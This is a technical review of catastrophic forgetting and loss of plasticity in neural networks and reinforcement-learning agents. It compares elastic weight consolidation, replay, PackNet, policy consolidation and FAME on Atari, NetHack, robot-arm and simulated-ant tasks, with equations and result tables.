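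A robot that slips on oil has to respond before it hits the ground, and only a policy with fixed weights and a memory is fast enough. Its designers must simulate a wide enough range of conditions in advance. Liu and colleagues had to design their generator of robots by hand and say that this may be difficult for other tasks. Programmers' reactions are harder to simulate than loads and friction, so a completion model has more to gain from real feedback, and a wait of two hours does little harm.

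Operators can limit the damage from forgetting by keeping a copy of the old weights. If a new version fails at something the old one could do, they can restore the copy, but they then lose what the new version learned.

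## Atari games learned one after another: catastrophic forgetting and the main remedies

Researchers have tried to keep old and new skills in one network since 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how quickly training on something new can destroy an old skill.

### Sums with one, then sums with two

McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a 2 and kept testing it on the first set. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the score on the first set fell from 100 to 20 per cent within five rounds of the new training, to 1 per cent after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. Even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets, performance fell sharply in the first rounds.

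People also forget old material as they learn new material, but more slowly than networks do. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network the same task. After enough new training for people to forget about half of the old pairs, the network had forgotten almost all of them. It learned all the pairs when it trained on both lists together.

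Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognising them. Further learning also often made the networks worse at telling studied items from new ones. Ratcliff tried several changes, including starting a network with some knowledge already in place, but none solved these two problems.

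These tests may exaggerate how much the networks forgot. They counted an answer as wrong if any output was too far from its target, and a network can fail that test while its weights still hold much of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg therefore measured how long relearning took and found that it was often very quick. Ding and colleagues' language model similarly regained its mathematical ability after brief retraining on mathematics. French notes that later work found cases of more severe forgetting.

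According to French, many early remedies made the internal activations for different inputs overlap less, for example by strengthening the most active units and damping the rest. This reduced forgetting as long as there weren't too many patterns to learn, but networks with such sparse activations generalised less well to new examples.

### One network, ten games

Games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, became a standard test for learning agents after DeepMind trained deep Q-networks, one per game, to play many of them from the screen image. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained a single network on ten games in turn.

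The agent estimates Q(s,a) for each of 18 joystick actions and, apart from occasional random moves, takes the action with the highest estimate. It outputs values rather than probabilities, so it is not strictly a policy network, but it also acts in a single pass and uses mostly the same weights for every game.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew each set of ten games from 19 that a network could play at human level when trained on that game alone. The agent played one game for a long stretch before moving to another, and sometimes returned to earlier games. They regularly tested it on all ten. Each game's score was 0 for random play and was capped at 1 for human-level play or better, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1, and the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time.

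### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' remedy, elastic weight consolidation, makes each weight harder to move the more it matters to earlier games. Suppose training on game A has ended at weights θ*, and later training moves them by δ = θ − θ*. The exact expression for the change in A's loss, given earlier, has a slope term and a curvature term. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, which leaves

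ΔL_A ≈ ½ · δᵀHδ

where H is now the curvature at θ*. For a network with a million weights, H has a million million entries, far too many to store. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, and estimates it by the Fisher information:

F_i = average of (∂log π(a|s)/∂θ_i)²

For a policy network, the average covers situations from game A and the actions the policy takes there. F_i is large if a small change in weight i noticeably changes the probabilities of those actions. It needs only first derivatives, which training computes anyway, and it can't be negative. Near a minimum, it serves as an estimate of the curvature. Putting F in place of H and adding the result to the loss for the next game, B, gives

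L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

The constant λ sets how much the old game counts. Each weight behaves as if a spring of stiffness λF_i held it to its old value. Suppose training on game B alone would move a weight from 0 to 1, and game B's loss has a curvature of 1 in that direction. The weight then settles at 1/(1 + λF_i), which is 0.1 when λF_i = 9 and 0.91 when λF_i = 0.1.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the same penalty from Bayes' rule. If the data for the two games are independent, then

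log p(θ|A,B) = log p(B|θ) + log p(θ|A) + constant

The first term on the right is −L_B(θ). The second contains all the information from A's data about the weights. The Laplace approximation replaces p(θ|A) with a bell curve centred on θ*, whose width for each weight depends on F_i. Taking the logarithm of this curve gives a quadratic penalty.

The Fisher information also describes how the KL divergence grows when the weights change slightly. For a policy network, the penalty therefore approximates KL(old‖new) on the old game's situations, without needing the old data.

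Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to all weights equally protected the first task much better, but the network could not learn the second properly. When the penalty on each weight was set by its Fisher information, the network learned the second task without forgetting the first. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method substantially reduced forgetting, but found that the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

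On Atari, the agent with the penalty learned to play several of the ten games, but it didn't match the total score of ten separate networks. It also relied on a separate model to identify the current game from the screen, and each game had its own buffer of recent experience and a small number of its own weights in every layer.

### Where the spring model breaks

Keeping only the diagonal of H treats the weights as if they acted independently. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights, each with Fisher information F. Raising both by 1 changes the sum by 2 and raises the old loss by 2F, but the penalty at λ = 1 is only F. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, but the penalty is still F. The penalty is therefore too small for the first change and unnecessary for the second.

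The approximation is also accurate only near the old parameters. A policy with a single logit that picks the right action 99 per cent of the time has a Fisher information of about 0.01, because small changes to the logit barely affect its action probabilities. If later training pushes the logit to zero, the policy chooses at random. The quadratic approximation gives a KL divergence of 0.10 for this change, but the true figure is 0.64.

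Kirkpatrick and colleagues looked for errors of this kind by adding random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise that was mostly confined to weights with low Fisher information did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the estimates carry information about importance. They then restricted the noise to directions that, according to the Fisher information, should not affect the output at all, but it did as much damage as the noise mostly confined to unimportant weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant, which they consider probably its main limitation.

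Elastic weight consolidation needs little extra memory, since it stores only two extra numbers per weight, the old value and the stiffness. The penalties for several games add up to a single quadratic penalty, so this storage needn't grow as games are added. But each new game adds stiffness and none is removed, which must eventually make the weights hard to change. The method also depends on identifying when one game ends and another begins, because it computes the Fisher information at that point.

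### Replay of stored experience

Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for learning many tasks, because they expected the store of old experience to grow with the number of tasks. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, showed that a limited store can still prevent much of the forgetting. Their method, CLEAR, trains on half new and half stored experience. This is close to training on all the tasks at once, which let even the three-weight junction robot keep both of its skills.

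Stored actions come from an older policy, μ, so they are off-policy. CLEAR corrects for this by multiplying each replayed policy-gradient update by π(a|s)/μ(a|s), where π is the current policy and the ratio is capped at a maximum. If the old policy took an action 50 per cent of the time and the current one takes it 5 per cent of the time, the multiplier is 0.1.

This correction alone does little to restore an action that the policy has almost stopped choosing. If the action in the example has an advantage of 1, the replayed updates raise its logit at an average rate of only 0.05. CLEAR therefore adds a penalty on KL(μ‖π), computed only on replayed situations, which pulls the current policy back towards the stored one. Before any scaling of the two terms, the penalty raises the logit at a rate of 0.45, nine times as fast. A similar penalty keeps the critic's value estimates close to their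 old values.

Rolnick and colleagues trained agents on a repeating cycle of three tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments that the agent sees in first person. The table gives the average reward over all of training, so both slow learning and forgetting lower the figures.

| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
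| All tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| In turn, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| In turn, CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without the pull towards old outputs | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with one-quarter replay | 30.28 | 7.83 | 17.86 |
| CLEAR with replay only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

One network learned all three tasks at once at least as well as three separate networks did, so the tasks were compatible, and the losses in the third row came from training on them one after another. CLEAR recovered most of what was lost. Rolnick and colleagues say it virtually eliminated forgetting, although its average on the keys-and-doors task was still 12 per cent below the average from training on all three tasks at once. They also report that CLEAR outperformed elastic weight consolidation.

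CLEAR doesn't need to know when the task changes. Cutting its buffer from 50 million stored experiences to 5 million made almost no difference, and having more stored experience didn't slow new learning. When Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth task at various points in the cycle, CLEAR learned it equally well early and late. An agent trained only on replayed experience learned the task worse when it came later, because new experience then made up a smaller share of the buffer.

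Three recurring tasks are an easy test of replay. With a hundred tasks and half of each batch used for replay, each old task would get about 0.5 per cent of the training data, and some might not recur for a long time.

Generated replay avoids storing the old data. Anthony Robins proposed an early version in 1995, in which a network rehearses artificial inputs labelled with its own earlier outputs. Newer versions train a generative model to produce realistic examples of past experience. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, mention one that uses a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, to reproduce successful episodes from each earlier task. But the generator is usually a neural network too, so if it learns the tasks in turn, it also needs protection from forgetting. Whatever it fails to reproduce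 is not rehearsed.

### Separate weights for each task

The surest way to protect an old task is to never change the weights it uses. A progressive network adds a new set of layers for each task, freezes the earlier layers and passes their activations to the new ones as extra input. PackNet instead keeps the network the same size. After each task, it removes the least useful weights, freezes the rest and reuses the removed ones for the next task. A stored mask records which weights each task uses.

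Neither progressive networks nor PackNet forgets anything, as long as the current task is identified. Progressive networks get larger with each new task. Sun and colleagues describe a related design in which the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and the amount of computation grows with the square of that number. PackNet requires the number of tasks to be specified in advance, and each task leaves fewer free weights for the next.

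A network can forget nothing and still perform poorly. When Sun and colleagues trained PackNet on sequences of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, it had no forgetting, but its average success rate was only 49.1 per cent, so it must have failed to learn many of the tasks. A network that restarted from random weights for each task finished with an average of 9.3 per cent across all ten. It had lost 71.0 points to forgetting, so it had averaged 80.3 per cent just after training on each task. Saving a copy of that network after each task would have beaten PackNet by 31 points, but would have taken ten times the storage.

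### Forgetting without a change of game

An agent can also forget while playing a single game, because its training data change as it improves. Later parts of an Atari game may look quite different from the opening, and the agent reaches them regularly only once it plays the opening well.

In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020), Fedus and colleagues waited until an agent's score stopped rising and then copied its network into a second agent. The second agent continued from where the first had got stuck and trained without changing the first agent's weights. It made further progress in most games. This suggests that the first network could learn the later part of a game, but not without damaging its play in the earlier part. Fedus and colleagues argue that such interference helps explain both why scores level off and why Atari agents need so much practice.

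Smaller changes happen all the time. In 2022, Schaul and colleagues found that a handful of updates changed the action that agents like the deep Q-network preferred in a large share of states, which they called policy churn. A Q-network is especially prone to churn because it takes the action with the highest estimate, however small the lead. If two actions have estimates of 1.00 and 0.99, an update for some other situation that shifts them by 0.02 relative to each other can reverse the choice. In a policy network that is almost evenly split between two actions, a small shift would only move the probability of choosing one of them from just above half to just below. Churn isn't necessarily harmful, and Schaul and colleagues suggest it helps agents explore.

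### Policy consolidation

When there are no boundaries between tasks, there is no obvious time to compute Fisher information or freeze weights. In *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019) instead keep a record of the policy at several timescales throughout training. They use a chain of networks in which only the first, π₁, acts. The rest are hidden networks, and each changes more slowly than the one before it.

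The idea comes from a model of memory in synapses, the connections between brain cells, in which liquid flows through a row of connected beakers. The level in the first beaker represents the current strength of the connection, and learning adds or removes liquid there. A brief change soon fades as liquid flows between the beakers, but a lasting one gradually raises or lowers the level in the wide beakers at the far end. Flow from or to these wide beakers then moves the first beaker's level back towards its long-term value after any later disturbance.

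An earlier version by Kaplanis and colleagues gave every weight its own row of beakers. But a small change in a weight can alter behaviour a lot, and a large one may hardly affect it, so the new version compares the networks' action probabilities. In its basic form, the loss is

L = L(π₁) + Σ g_k · KL(π_k‖π_{k+1})

where L(π₁) is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, g_k sets how strongly neighbouring networks pull on each other, and the divergences are averages over the situations the agent currently visits. A further penalty limits how far each network moves in one update. In most of the experiments there were seven hidden networks, and this penalty was four times as heavy for each network as for the one before. For the last network it was therefore 4⁷, or about 16,000, times as heavy as for the one that acts.

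Kaplanis and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking bodies rather than Atari. Agents switched between two similar tasks every million steps for 20 million steps, and the consolidation process received no signal that the task had changed. Policy consolidation did better on average than several versions of PPO. On a pair of humanoid tasks, no PPO agent learned both, while policy consolidation kept improving on each. It also did at least as well as PPO on every single task.

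In another experiment, simulated ants learned to wrestle by playing only against the latest version of themselves. The final agents trained with policy consolidation beat almost all of their earlier versions. Some of the PPO agents lost to many of their earlier versions, so they had forgotten how to beat opponents they could once beat.

The method needs several extra networks, and its designers have to choose the range of timescales in advance. It also has no direct check on behaviour in absent tasks, because the divergences don't cover situations from those tasks. The slow networks retain what they learned about an absent task only because they change so little.

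### FAME: one learner for the new task, one for all of them

Sun and colleagues at the University of Alberta and elsewhere propose FAME, a method that does check behaviour on earlier tasks. They define forgetting as the divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the situations the old policy visited in the old task. They don't average over the situations the new policy visits, because it may no longer visit those that used to matter.

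FAME uses two networks. A fast learner trains on the current task, and a meta learner holds a policy for all the tasks so far. When a task begins, FAME briefly tries three starting points for the fast learner: the fast learner's weights from the last task, the meta learner's policy and random weights. It then uses whichever earns the most reward.

When the task ends, the meta learner trains to minimise the sum of the forgetting measures for all tasks. Let π_i be the fast learner's policy after task i, and π_M the meta learner's. If the divergence is KL, each term is

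KL(π_i‖π_M) = Σ π_i(a|s) · log π_i(a|s) − Σ π_i(a|s) · log π_M(a|s)

The first sum doesn't depend on the meta learner. Minimising the total therefore means making the actions from each task as probable as possible, which is behavioural cloning on a mixture of all the tasks. The data come from the last part of training on each task and amount to 1 or 2 per cent of all the data. FAME is a form of replay that keeps new learning and long-term storage in separate networks.

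Sun and colleagues tested FAME on seven modes of the Atari game Freeway and ten modes of Space Invaders, with a million steps of PPO for each mode. The table gives the average normalised score across all modes at the end of training, and forward transfer. Here forward transfer compares the learning curve on each mode with that of a network trained from scratch, so 0 means no gain and 1 would mean perfect play from the start.

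| Method | Freeway, score | Freeway, transfer | Space Invaders, score | Space Invaders, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start for each mode | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary continued training | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Progressive network | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| PackNet | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| FAME | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

FAME's final scores are much higher than those of the other methods, although each figure averages only three runs. Its advantage in transfer is much smaller, and on Space Invaders ordinary continued training did about as well. Modes of one game have much in common, so old weights are a good starting point. Learning them in sequence is easier than learning the ten different games that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used.

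Sun and colleagues built a harder mixture from three games in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, arranged in random sequences of seven stages. The final average on MinAtar's version of Space Invaders was 18.72 for FAME and 4.95 for ordinary continued training. When a game came back, FAME started from the meta learner 95.1 per cent of the time. For a new game, it more often started from random weights.

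On the simulated robot arm, the version of FAME that compares policies by Wasserstein distance reached 76.7 per cent over ten tasks, and the version that uses KL reached 73.3. Both were well above PackNet's 49.1 and closer to the 80.3 that ten separate networks would have reached. For the bell-shaped distributions these policies use, the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the spreads. Two policies that produce nearly the same movement therefore count as close, even if their distributions are so narrow that they hardly overlap.

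FAME requires known task boundaries, and all tasks must have the same kinds of input and action. Within a task, the fast learner trains in the ordinary way, so the method does not protect against the forgetting that Fedus and colleagues found within a single game.

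## NetHack: losing skills in states that training stops visiting

Fedus and colleagues' Atari results suggest that learning the later part of a game can damage an agent's play in the earlier part. A skill needed only late in a long task can also decay while the agent is still practising the beginning. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) shows that such decay can ruin fine-tuning, the further training of a network that already has useful skills.

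A task has near states, which the agent meets soon after the start, and distant states, which it can reach only through the near ones. Early in fine-tuning, almost all the data come from near states, so when training on them interferes with the agent's behaviour in distant states, nothing corrects it.

This happens in two common cases. In a state coverage gap, the pretrained policy performs well in distant states but poorly in near ones, usually because its earlier training didn't include the near ones. In an imperfect cloning gap, the policy is a copy of an expert that can do the whole task, but the copy has small flaws that add up over many moves. If the expert makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 moves and the copy once in 100, the expert survives 300 moves 97 per cent of the time and the copy only 5 per cent. The copy therefore seldom reaches the distant states, even if it would act well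 there.

### Forgetting the way home

Wołczyk and colleagues demonstrate the state coverage gap with an agent on a line. It starts at home, must walk right to an apple M steps away, and must then walk back. A step in the correct direction earns 1, a step in the wrong direction earns −1, and the episode ends after 100 steps at most. The agent observes a single number o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back. It goes right with probability

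π(right|o) = σ(w·o + b)

The weight w can affect the two journeys differently, while the bias b shifts both in the same direction, as the junction robot's shared weight does. A large negative w with b = 0 solves the whole task.

Pretraining covers only the way back, where left is correct. If the weights start at zero, every update moves (w, b) along (−c, −1), and a total movement k gives these logits:

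way back: −k(1 + c²)  way out: −k(1 − c²)

The agent goes left on the way back, as it should. If c is below 1, it also tends to go left on the way out, where it has had no training.

Fine-tuning then starts from home, and the updates move (w, b) along (−c, 1). A total movement of t(−c, 1) raises the logit on the way out by t(1 + c²), which the agent needs, but also raises the logit on the way back by t(1 − c²), which is harmful. When c = 0.1, the increases are 1.01t and 0.99t, so the agent unlearns the way back almost as fast as it learns the way out.

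| Stage (c = 0.1) | Goes right on the way out (%) | Goes left on the way back (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 2 | 98 |
| During fine-tuning | 50 | 54 |
| Later in fine-tuning | 65 | 39 |

Suppose the apple is 30 steps away. An agent that goes right 65 per cent of the time ends up, on average, 30 steps to the right after 100 steps, so it begins to reach the apple regularly only at about this stage. By then it is more likely than not to turn the wrong way when it gets there. If c is 1, the harmful term is zero and the agent forgets nothing. In experiments with REINFORCE, Wołczyk and colleagues found more forgetting when c was smaller, and when the apple was further away and the agent took longer to reach it.

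The paper illustrates the imperfect cloning gap with two states, a start and a goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in which it moves to the goal or stays there, 0.99 for waiting at the start, and 0 for falling back from the goal. The parameter θ is the chance of leaving the start, and it also affects the chance of staying at the goal. At θ = 1 the agent always stays at the goal, and its return is 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. A copy with θ = 0.95 falls back about once in twenty steps. Because waiting at the start gives nearly as much reward as leaving it, gradient ascent then lowers θ to 0.08, and the agent almost stops going to the goal. If the copy had started with θ above 0.975, training would have brought θ back to 1. The final return is still 9.93, so the example shows that a small copying error can send training in the wrong direction, but not that this must greatly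 reduce the return.

### Fine-tuning a copied NetHack player

NetHack is a computer game from 1987 in which the player explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels, fetches an amulet from the bottom and escapes with it. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and death is final. Wołczyk and colleagues used one type of character, the human monk. They started with a network that Tuyls and colleagues had trained in 2023 by behavioural cloning on 115 billion steps played by AutoAscend, a hand-written program. The network scored 5,218 points, then the best result for a neural network with this character, but unlike AutoAscend it rarely left the first level.

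Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned with a version of PPO, using increases in the game's score as the reward. They tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, and two penalties on KL(pretrained‖current). The cloning penalty averages this divergence over stored states from AutoAscend's games, while kickstarting averages it over the states that the current policy visits. The table gives averages over 1,000 games per run.

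| Training | Score | Dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no fine-tuning | 5,218 | – |
| PPO from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with the cloning penalty | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning cut the agent's score to one-eighth of its original value, below that of an agent trained from scratch. Elastic weight consolidation made the drop smaller, but the agent still did worse than before fine-tuning. With kickstarting, the agent scored twice the 2023 record.

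The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of retention, because Wołczyk and colleagues also switched off the usual reward for random behaviour when they used a retention method. That reward may have hastened the decline in plain fine-tuning. They defined the distant states as everything below the first level, but forgetting how to play there can't easily explain the whole collapse. The pretrained network rarely went below the first level, so most of its points probably came from that level, where the agent was still training. The agent may also have lost the ability to survive late in a long game, a skill it would stop practising once it started to die early. Games lasted 7,756 turns on average after plain fine-tuning, compared with 24,436 after kickstarting.

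### Starting the agent in a later stage

A fine-tuned agent may start with the skills it needs for later stages but lose them before it gets there. If it then learns those stages no faster than a new network would, an ordinary learning curve can make the forgetting look like poor transfer from pretraining. To distinguish the two, researchers can place copies of the agent directly in the later stages throughout fine-tuning and measure how well they do, without training on the results.

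Wołczyk and colleagues let AutoAscend play NetHack until it first entered level 4, saved the game, and had the agent continue from there. They made 200 such saves and tested the agent on them every 25 million steps. Under plain fine-tuning, the agent's performance from these saves fell rapidly. Kickstarting and the cloning penalty both improved it consistently, while elastic weight consolidation helped only for a time.

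They made another 200 saves at the entrance to Sokoban, a side branch of the dungeon where the player pushes boulders into pits. Here the cloning penalty preserved the skill better than kickstarting did. AutoAscend's stored games include Sokoban, so the cloning penalty keeps training the agent on it. Kickstarting applies only to states the agent reaches, and early in fine-tuning the agent never gets that far. Kickstarting still led to a higher total score, since hardly any agents reached Sokoban in a normal game.

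Solving Sokoban brings no immediate points, so plain fine-tuning also gives the agent some incentive to abandon it for behaviour that scores sooner. The equipment it provides is valuable later in the game, but an agent that dies early never benefits from it. A drop in this skill is therefore weaker evidence of accidental forgetting than the drop on level 4.

Wołczyk and colleagues tested the state coverage gap in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They pretrained an agent on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from Room 1. They used PPO with an added reward for reaching unfamiliar states, because the game gives points very rarely. Throughout fine-tuning, they measured how often the agent succeeded when it started in Room 7. With plain fine-tuning, the success rate fell considerably. It began to recover when the agent reached the room by itself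 after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its original level. Both the cloning penalty and elastic weight consolidation kept the success rate stable.

On the whole game, the cloning penalty gave the best scores. Elastic weight consolidation learned faster than plain fine-tuning but levelled off at a lower score, although it had preserved the old skill. In tests with other starting rooms, the cloning penalty prevented the early drop in every room except Room 14.

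### Robot tasks in a different order

The clearest results come from a simulated robot arm that had to complete four tasks in a row: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg, and push an object around a wall. The pretrained policy had mastered the last two tasks but never practised the first two. Under plain fine-tuning, the arm lost both known skills while it learned the first two tasks, and overall it did no better than an arm trained from scratch. With the cloning penalty, it completed all four tasks in 80 per cent of attempts. Keeping 10,000 steps of experience from the known tasks in the training data was the second most effective method, and elastic weight consolidation was the third.

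Kickstarting failed completely on *Montezuma's Revenge* and the robot tasks. In a state coverage gap, the pretrained policy performs poorly in near states, but kickstarting still makes the agent imitate it there. The cloning penalty lets the agent change its behaviour in near states while preserving it in distant ones. This suggests a rough rule of using the cloning penalty when there is a state coverage gap, although Wołczyk and colleagues recommend trying both methods when in doubt.

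They also varied how many new tasks came before the known ones. The table shows forward transfer on pushing an object around a wall, on the scale Sun and colleagues used, where 0 means no gain.

| New tasks before the known ones | Plain fine-tuning | Elastic weight consolidation | Cloning penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

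The figures for plain fine-tuning are so uncertain that none is clearly above zero. The same pretrained skills gave almost the maximum benefit when the cloning penalty protected them, so the pretraining was not at fault. When Wołczyk and colleagues changed only the order of the tasks, putting the two known ones first, there was no forgetting, and plain fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods or slightly better.

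New tasks can cause forgetting even when they differ only slightly from the old ones. In another sequence, the arm faced its two known tasks twice, first with a constant added to every number in its input and then in their original form. Adding 0.01 caused no forgetting, adding 0.1 caused some, and adding 1 wiped out both skills. Larger networks did not reliably forget less. As few as 100 stored examples countered the forgetting well enough to keep final performance good, though the known skills dropped further at first.

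### Support, limits and a rival explanation

Other researchers had met the problem before Wołczyk and colleagues analysed it. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on large robot models, describes the loss of pretrained behaviour as a central failure mode of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. It cites Video PreTraining, a 2022 project by Baker and colleagues whose agent learned to play Minecraft from videos of people playing. Without a KL penalty towards the pretrained policy, that agent improved at first and then collapsed.

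*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) studies agents pretrained on a fixed dataset and attributes their early decline to another cause, overestimated values in states missing from the data. When an agent starts acting for itself, it reaches these states, and the inflated estimates can pull its policy towards bad actions. A penalty for departing from the pretrained policy would also help here, so the success of retention methods doesn't prove that forgetting was the problem. Wołczyk and colleagues reduced the risk of bad estimates in NetHack by training the critic for 500 million steps before updating the policy. The two causes can also combine, since bad updates in near states can spread to distant ones through the shared weights.

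Fine-tuning after imitation doesn't always end in collapse. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (September 2026) trained two small language models to play NetHack by choosing among 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring or fighting. The models first imitated a larger one and then trained with PPO, which raised their average scores from 542 to 831 and from 626 to 1,016. After imitation, both already reached an average depth of more than four levels, so they were visiting more of the states they needed to master. The skills are also ordinary program code, which training can't overwrite, so the models could forget when to use a skill but not how to carry it out.

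Language models may also be less prone to this kind of loss. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved their earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did.

*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to changing which states an agent practises in. Its NetHack agent has a controller that switches between several sub-policies, each with its own reward. A sub-policy takes over wherever the others have brought the agent, so it trains on states beyond the opening of the game. After 30 billion steps, the agent clearly outperformed agents without this structure. But interference remains possible because the controller and sub-policies share a single network, and no sub-policy can practise in parts of the dungeon that the agent never reaches.

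### Where NetHack stands at the end of 2026

Scores are a poor guide to progress in NetHack. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can collect points indefinitely by staying where it is safe. Cupiał and colleagues' better model reached level 5.86 on average with 1,016 points, while the kickstarted agent of 2024 scored ten times as much but reached only level 2.66, though the two experiments had different settings. The same critique proposes rewarding the agent for each new part of the dungeon it sees. On a measure of this kind, kickstarting still scored 1,551 in 2024, against 150 for plain fine-tuning, so retention did more than help the agent collect points on one level.

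In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra won the game on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt and after 37,140 turns. Kenny believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. The model wrote its own software for playing, including helper programs for tedious actions and files it used as memory.

In November, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) reported in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that a search system from their software-testing company, Antithesis, finds a winning sequence of moves within five minutes in nearly 80 per cent of generated dungeons. Cupiał and colleagues wrote in September that results from agents trained on the game itself do not come close to solving it.

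## A simulated ant on changing ground: when a network stops being able to learn

The fine-tuned NetHack agents lost skills they already had. Long training can also cause the opposite failure, loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new. This matters for any agent that has to keep training, but not for a robot like the A1, which adapts with fixed weights once trained.

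### New friction every two million steps

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, studied the problem with a simulated four-legged robot, the ant. A policy network sets the torque at its eight joints. The ant earns reward for moving forward and for each time step it completes, and loses some for large torques and hard contacts. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the ant jumps too high. After every two million steps, the friction between its feet and the floor changes to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00. The values are drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so half of them are below 0.2. After each change, the ant has to relearn how to walk fast.

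The agents trained with PPO, using separate policy and critic networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units. Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the friction first changed, then kept getting worse. With the methods that preserved plasticity, the reward dropped at each change and then recovered.

PPO also failed when friction was fixed at an intermediate value. It improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode and could not relearn to walk efficiently. Dohare and colleagues point out that the agent forgot a good policy and then couldn't learn another. Most earlier experiments with such robots stopped at about three million steps, too early to show the collapse.

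An ant that walks badly also collects poor training data, so its decline might not come from the network alone. The same study therefore includes image classification, where the data don't depend on the learner. A network learned a series of about equally hard tasks, each of which was to tell apart two classes of image, such as cats and houses. The network reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it was at best slightly more accurate than a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

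### Optimiser settings, weight decay and fresh units

Part of the ant's problem came from the Adam update rule, which divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. At the default settings, the first average covers roughly the last ten updates and the second roughly the last thousand. If gradients suddenly become large after a quiet period, the first average therefore rises much faster than the second. Suppose they jump from near zero to a constant value. After n updates, the size of the step relative to its normal size is

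(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / √(1 − 0.999ⁿ)

which peaks at about 6.6 after a dozen updates. If both averages use 0.99, the ratio is √(1 − 0.99ⁿ) and never exceeds 1. Standard Adam did make very large updates to the ant's networks, and the 0.99 setting made them much smaller. The ant then did much better, but its performance still declined after the first two changes of friction.

Adding weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, largely preserved the ant's ability to adapt. Used alone, it had to be strong (10⁻³) to do this, and the agent then got stuck with a mediocre policy. Weaker decay did not prevent a large decline.

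Continual backpropagation, the method Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps replacing the units that contribute least. It tracks a usefulness score for each hidden unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w_out|

where h is the unit's output and w_out are the weights that carry it to the next layer. At intervals, the method gives the unit with the lowest score new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore has no effect on the network's output until training gives it one, and it is exempt from replacement for its first 10,000 updates. In the ant's networks, the replacement rate was 10⁻⁴ per update, or one unit per layer in about 39 updates.

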